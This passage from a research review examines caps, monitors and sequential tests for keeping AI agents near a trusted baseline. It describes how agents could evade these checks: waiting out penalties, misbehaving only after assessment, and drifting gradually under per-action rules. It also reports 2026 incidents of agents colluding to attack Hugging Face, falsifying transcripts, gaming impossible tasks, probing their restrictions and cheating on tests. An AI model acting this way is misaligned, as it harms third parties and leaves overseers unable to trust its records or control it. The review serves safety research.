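Lamb and colleagues compared 11 training rewards. Two simple ones both give 1 for success within budget and 0 for failure within budget. They differ only for runs that go over budget, which get 0 under one reward and −1 under the other, even if they complete the task.

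This small difference changes what an agent should do near its limit. Suppose success earns 1, stopping earns 0, and a last attempt will either succeed within the limit, with probability p, or exceed it. If exceeding the limit earns 0, the attempt is worth p on average, so it is always at least as good as stopping. If exceeding the limit earns −1, the attempt is worth p − (1 − p) on average, so it is better than stopping only if p is above 50%. The zero-reward rule thus keeps the incentive to gamble that Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved for agents near a limit.

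The results fit this reasoning. The −1 rule generally gave the best compliance but reduced success somewhat. Lamb and colleagues measured this loss by comparing each method's success rate within budget with that of the best method at the same budget. On average, the −1 rule fell short by 6.0 percentage points and the zero-reward rule by 3.3. A more complex reward, which penalised both the frequency and the size of overspending, had the smallest average gap, at 2.9 points. No reward produced perfect compliance.

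Stopping training runs at the limit did 7.6 points worse than letting them continue without reward. A run that stops at the limit contains no overspending for training to discourage. If the same holds for a cap on departure, an operator should enforce the cap in deployment but let simulated training runs continue past it.

The trained behaviour extended to budgets not used in training. For step budgets, it also extended to harder AppWorld tasks and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. This is more encouraging than the DarkRoom result, but these agents had trained on six budgets instead of one.

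Agents trained to respect a budget counted in steps also packed more work into each step. Three of these agents made about 1.9 app calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32, while an agent trained only on success made about one. The instructions encouraged this, and it did no harm. But a safety cap that counted every departure equally, whatever its size, could encourage fewer, larger departures.

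Two other differences limit how far these results apply to a cap on departure. First, an agent can always keep to a token budget by stopping, but an agent that stops falls behind a baseline that would have continued. Second, Lamb and colleagues wanted their agents to use the full budget, so it was a success that agents generally used more steps and tokens when given a larger one. An operator with a safety cap would prefer the agent to use as little of it as possible, and telling the agent how much slack remains might lead it to use more.

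### Checks while the agent is running

An operator who can't rely on training can check each action before the agent takes it. Tomashevskiy tested a check whose threshold is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps. The tests used four driving simulations (merging, highway traffic, an intersection and a racetrack), each with four levels of change in the traffic. The same trained policy drove with and without the check, so the comparison isolates the effect of the check.

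The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%, and it fell in all 16 combinations of simulation and traffic. In the merging task with the most change, however, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper reports almost identical standard deviations for the collision rate, a risk score and the distance to other vehicles, which suggests a reporting error because these quantities have very different scales.

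The tests support checking actions at run time more than they support deriving the threshold from a total budget. Tomashevskiy compared the check only with driving without it, so a fixed threshold might have worked as well as one derived from the budget. The paper doesn't report whether each run stayed within its total budget.

The formula may also allow an agent that has been careful until the last step to use its whole budget in one action, a weakness that the average collision rate would not reveal. In the earlier example, with 15 units and 500 steps, the threshold starts at 0.03. If the agent uses nothing, the threshold rises to 0.15 after 400 steps and to 15 at the last step. The adjustment for traffic can lower these values but does not remove the rise. A fixed maximum per action would prevent the agent from using the whole budget at once.

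*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) combines a run-time check with a trusted policy that takes over when the check fails. Before each action, the method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the trusted policy. The agent may take the action if the sum is below the budget.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has used 12. If the next action and the trusted policy's behaviour after it could use another 9, the total is 21, which is within the budget, so the agent may act. Later, the agent has used 18 and the estimate for the next action and what follows is 8. The total is 26, so the trusted policy acts instead. The full method also gives less weight to later use of the budget. Because the estimate includes budget use after the handover to the trusted policy, it covers slow recoveries like that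 of the factory machine. Tomashevskiy's check counts only what the next action uses.

The pessimistic estimate comes from a learned model of the environment, with a penalty added wherever the model is uncertain. As the agent gathers data, the penalty shrinks and the agent can act in more situations. The agent also practises inside the learned model, where each run ends as soon as the check would hand control to the trusted policy. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the trusted policy would have obtained from there. It therefore learns to avoid a handover when it can obtain more reward by staying in control without exceeding the limit.

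Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning, although the actual cost of an episode can still exceed it. The proof requires a trusted policy whose expected cost, from every state, is no higher than that of the best policy that respects the budget. A baseline that people have observed only in familiar situations may not meet this condition after an agent has led it into unfamiliar ones.

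Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER outperformed competing methods on both safety and reward in two sets of simulated tasks, and they also tested it on physical hardware. Of these methods, SOOPER is the closest to a capped agent with a baseline, but it counts total cost from zero, so the trusted policy's own costs also count against the budget.

A run-time check can limit a policy that has never learned to stay within the budget, as Prinster and colleagues' experiments with Conformal Policy Control also showed. To use one, the operator needs a good cost estimate and a safe alternative action. The navigation results suggest where such a check would be most useful, but Tetteh and Fleming did not test a trusted fallback in those experiments.

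### Agents with no reason to evade the limit

Apart from the hardware tests of SOOPER, all these results come from simulated environments or replayed records. A program counted the cost or the tokens, and no experiment let the agent alter the count or rewarded it for doing so. In a real deployment, operators may have to infer harm from incomplete records that the agent helps to produce.

The tests were also too small to show that serious breaches are rare. Even if none of 100 episodes goes over budget, the true violation rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. Three training runs are too few to estimate reliably how often training produces an unsafe agent.

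An agent that planned around the limit could exploit rules that worked in these tests. A-Lag lowers its penalty rate after each episode that stays under budget, so such an agent could stay under budget until the rate reached zero and then exceed the budget by a large amount in one episode. Kwon and colleagues' network had no incentive to do this, because its training rewarded only accurate imitation of the teacher. Researchers would have to train agents that gain from exceeding a limit, and let them practise against the rule that enforces it, to find out whether agents can evade it.

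## Observations of running systems: measuring departure and recorded incidents

The operator of a running system has to use logs, automatic judgements and alarms to estimate how far the agent has departed from the baseline, and can apply a cap only to that estimate.

### Reading departure from the logs

The most direct estimate of an agent's departure from the baseline uses the probability that the agent's model computes for each token it writes. The operator can store these probabilities, run the baseline on the same transcript, and take the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the baseline's for each token. By the chain rule, summing these logarithms over each run and averaging the sums over many of the agent's runs estimates its total KL divergence from the baseline.

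The sum for a single run is a noisy estimate. Suppose that at each of ten steps the agent has a 90% chance of picking A and a 10% chance of picking B, while the baseline picks each half the time. Each A adds 0.59 nats to the sum and each B subtracts 1.61. The true total is 3.7 nats, but a run with ten As gives 5.9 and a run with eight gives 1.5. An operator who stores the probabilities of all available actions can compute the divergence at each step directly, which removes most of this noise.

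Rare departures are harder to find this way. The agent described earlier uses 1 nat of divergence to cause a disaster in 9.5% of runs, and in all its other runs the sum is −0.1. There is a 37% chance that ten runs contain no disaster, in which case the operator would estimate a divergence slightly below zero.

Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, get more information from the same ratios. Their method draws samples from one known model, computes how much likelier a second model makes each sample, and sorts the samples by that ratio. The sorted list gives the highest probability the second model could assign to any event with a given probability under the first. In one example, three groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of one population and 40%, 20% and 40% of another. An event with a probability of 1% in the first population can have a probability of at most 4% in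 the second, whereas the total variation distance of 30% would allow up to 31%.

To use this method on an agent, an operator would have to sample whole runs from the baseline. The error limit grows with the largest ratio, which can be very large over a long run. If that ratio were 1,000, reducing the error limit to 1 percentage point would take on the order of ten billion sampled runs.

### Counting outcomes and tool calls

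Operators who rent a model often cannot see its probabilities, but they can count what the agent does. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes RiskGate, a system that compares the last 300 transaction outcomes and the last 200 tool calls with a reference for normal behaviour. For each, it computes the KL divergence between the recent and reference frequencies. It sets each alarm threshold by simulating 5,000 windows of unchanged behaviour and taking the divergence that only 0.5% of them exceed. The chance that at least one of the two measures raises a false alarm is then at most about 1% at any one check.

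The chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an operator who checks 100 separate windows has a 63% chance of at least one.

Measuring over a window also leaves out older departures. With four types of outcome, the threshold for 300 transactions would be about 0.02 nats. An agent that departed by 0.001 nats per transaction would exceed it in about 1.2% of windows, compared with 0.5% for an agent that had not changed. Over 10,000 independent transactions, the first agent's departure would total 10 nats. RiskGate could therefore warn of a sudden change, but an operator who wanted to cap the total would have to track it separately.

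RiskGate also adjusts its thresholds as it learns which alarms were justified. Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer false alarms to missed problems, yet the reward for this adjustment is −2 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed anomaly, which favors the opposite. They prove that the system always has a permitted response, but only because stopping the agent always counts as one. They have written a working version of the software but left experiments to later work.

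### A test that stays valid at every look

A sequential test lets the operator check after every task without raising the overall false-alarm rate. Suppose the baseline breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, and the operator wants to notice if the agent does so in about 10%. The operator keeps a score of the evidence against the agent, starting at 1. Each task with a violation multiplies the score by 10%/2%, or 5, and each task without one multiplies it by 90%/98%, or about 0.918. If the score reaches 20, control returns to the baseline.

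The table follows an agent that breaks the rule in tasks 8, 15 and 21.

| After task | Violations so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 14 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 15 | 2 | 8.26 |
| 20 | 2 | 5.40 |
| 21 | 3 | 26.99 |

The fallback starts after task 21. If the agent's true rate were 2%, the evidence would stay level on average, because 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however long the deployment lasts and however often the operator checks.

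Conventional confidence intervals become unreliable when they are checked repeatedly as data arrive. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 200 streams of 3,000 episodes and recalculated a conventional 95% confidence interval after every episode. The interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of streams. Intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5% of streams, but they were wider.

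The simple test can miss an agent that breaks the rule more often than the baseline. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) gives a formula for the violation rate below which the evidence tends to shrink, which is 5% in the example. An agent that broke the rule in 4% of tasks, twice as often as the baseline, would more likely than not never trigger the alarm, while its extra violations accumulated at an average of 20 per 1,000 tasks.

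Singh's remedy is to average the evidence for many possible violation rates, from just above the allowed one to nearly 100%. If the agent stops permanently at the alarm, the number of violations above the allowed rate stays below a limit on every run, even if the agent knows the rule. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. With an allowed rate of 2% and an alarm threshold of 20, it is about 106 excess violations in 1,000 tasks and 1,158 in 100,000. The baseline would cause about 20 violations in 1,000 tasks and 2,000 in 100,000, so the guarantee is loose for short deployments and more useful for long ones.

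This is the closest of these monitors to a cumulative cap because it gives a pathwise guarantee on a running total. But it treats all violations alike and raises the alarm only after the triggering violation has happened.

### When the judge misreads long runs

These tests need a correct count of violations or successes. For open-ended work, operators often use a second language model as a judge to do the counting. They check the judge against human labels once, then use its measured error rates to correct the scores of every agent.

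This correction fails if the judge makes different errors on different kinds of run. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not repeat, an earlier analysis of three judges of web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of true successes on the shortest third of runs and 18% to 48% on the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long runs can differ in other ways.

Such errors could make an agent wrongly appear to perform worse than the baseline. Suppose both succeed in 80% of tasks, but the baseline's runs are short and the agent's are long. If a judge recognises 84% of successes in short runs and 18% in long ones, and never marks a failure as a success, it would score the baseline's success rate at 67% and the agent's at about 14%. A cap on the shortfall would soon trigger the fallback. If the judge instead marked failures in long runs as successes, it could hide a real shortfall.

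People can correct the judge's undercount by checking a random sample of runs. Suppose the judge finds 146 successes in 1,000 long runs. People then check a random 100 of the 1,000 and find 65 successes that the judge missed. Each checked run represents ten, so the estimate rises by 650 to 796, close to the true count of 800.

In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the usual correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. Random checks kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent. The version of this method that stays valid under repeated looks assumes that the agent's success rate stays constant while the operator watches, as it might if the agent doesn't change and its tasks are drawn independently. If the agent drifts, which is the change the operator is looking for, this assumption fails and the guarantee no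 longer applies.

### Permitted actions that add up to unauthorised behaviour

Much control software for agents checks each action against fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden tools. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues that such checks cannot detect a gradual departure from what the operator authorised, because the operator may have authorised an overall pattern of behaviour. In one simulation, an agent chose among six permitted tools. In its first 50 steps, 72% of its actions only read or looked up data. In its last 50, 26% did, and 70% wrote or sent data. The rules forbade none of these actions, so the alarms looked the same in both periods.

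Fernandez presents this as a theorem about all rules that check one action at a time. As stated, the theorem is too broad. If the operator had authorised everything except a list of forbidden actions, such rules would capture that authorisation completely. The argument holds when the authorisation limits something that depends on many actions, such as the share of actions that write data. An operator can enforce such a limit with a running total, which the theorem does not cover.

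Fernandez's monitor keeps a fixed record of the agent's first 50 steps. It computes a score from changes in how often the agent uses each tool, the average risk rating of those tools, and how far the agent delegates work to others. In three simulated kinds of drift that began at step 50, the score crossed its alarm threshold between steps 130 and 258. In runs of 1,000 steps, it crossed the threshold between steps 336 and 802, so an agent could depart from its baseline for hundreds of steps before triggering the alarm.

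A second detector compared the agent with its own recent history. Its signal peaked and then weakened as the changed behaviour became part of that history. A KL penalty towards a moving reference has the same problem.

Fernandez also tested the monitor on events sent through a workflow automation tool and on an agent program with a scripted stand-in for the language model, but left tests with live language models to future work. All the tests included drift, so they cannot show how often the monitor would raise false alarms during a long period of normal behaviour.

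### An adversary that waits

An adversary who knows when monitoring will end can wait until then. Singh considers an adversary who can interfere with an agent's inputs but does nothing during an assessment, so the results look exactly as they would without the adversary. The adversary starts interfering once the evaluators have approved the agent and stopped watching.

Suppose evaluators approve a normal agent 95% of the time and then let it carry out 1,000 tasks unwatched. If interference after approval raises the violation rate from 2% to 50%, the expected number of extra violations is 1,000 × 0.48 × 0.95, or 456. A stricter test would lower this number only if it also approved normal agents less often. The same would be true for an agent that itself waited until the assessment ended to misbehave.

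Singh tested this with a simulated banking assistant. After each of 48 assessments, all of which ended in approval, the assistant carried out four more tasks, once with interference and once without. It committed 96 violations in the 192 tasks with interference and none in the 191 it completed without interference.

Continued monitoring reduced violations in a further test with 24 tasks per run, where the adversary was a language model that knew the monitor's rule and could see the current evidence. The monitor that averages over many rates lowered violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run and raised no alarm in 48 runs without interference. But it also cut the tasks carried out from 24.00 to 12.21. At the original rate, 12.21 tasks would have produced about six violations, so early stopping explains most of the reduction. The test took place in a sandbox with a trusted count of violations, which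 a real operator may not have.

### More attempts, more chances to lose control

An operator can also cap the number of attempts an agent may make at a task. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models what such a cap achieves. At each attempt the agent completes the task, stops safely, causes an effect outside its authorised scope (an escape), or tries again. Let e be the chance of an escape at each attempt and h the chance that the run ends at that attempt in any of the first three ways. The chance of an escape within K attempts is then

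(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The table uses an escape chance of 0.1% per attempt. When the task is solvable, the agent completes it in 10% of attempts. An agent that sometimes stops does so in 1% of attempts.

| Situation | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, agent sometimes stops | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Impossible task, agent sometimes stops | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
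| Impossible task, agent never stops | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |

A cap on attempts matters most when the agent cannot succeed and does not give up. The operator could keep the chance of escape on an impossible task below 5% by allowing 72 attempts to the agent that sometimes stops and 51 to the one that never stops.

The chance of escape is the rate at which the agent tries something outside its scope, multiplied by the fraction of those attempts that succeed in its environment. Better isolation lowers the second factor, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Giving the agent a way to stop may also help. Bouke cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, but on only 9% when it could refer the task to a person.

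These formulas assume that the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, but the results of Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest that an agent that knows how many attempts remain may take more risks near the end. Nobody can yet fit the full model to published results. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations and found that none recorded everything needed to fit it, and that 79 did not separate running out of attempts from failing the task.

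A limit on each agent also does not cap the total risk when many agents run at once. If each of 1,200 independent agents has a 0.1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 70%.

### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

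The operator would have needed a shared allowance like Wang's, instead of a cap on each agent, to limit what the group did together. A calculation that treats the agents as independent cannot describe a group that shares its findings. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the others.

The incident also undermines two ways of measuring departure. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, so estimates from logs need records that agents cannot alter. Many of the agents also had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. A shortfall cap that used the benchmark score as the reward would have counted a passing score obtained this way as a gain.

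METR acknowledges gaps in its evidence. The transcripts were so long that its investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and the data missed a small part of the activity.

OpenAI paused internal access to a model built to work for very long periods after the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), the company argues that checking single actions is no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would not approve. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the entire sequence and can pause the session. The user then decides whether the model may continue.

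OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention. Unlike Fernandez's tests, this involved a real model doing real work, but OpenAI was assessing its own system and published no detection or false-alarm rates.

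These cases are evidence about the assumptions behind a cap on total departure from a trusted baseline, but none of them tested such a cap. Bouke's audit of 22 incidents reported between January 2025 and September 2026 adds further evidence. In 13 of them, the agent carried on when it should have stopped or asked for help. Six involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its authorised scope. In the Hugging Face case, the 22% of benchmark tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. By Bouke's calculation, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This fits the attempts model, although the published figures do not include the chance of escape per attempt.

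In another incident, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command failed because of a configuration error, and it tried seven more times. A fallback that depends on such a command needs testing too. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics site on 18 June 2026, and the company discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August. A cap that relied on that discovery would have returned control to the baseline far too late.
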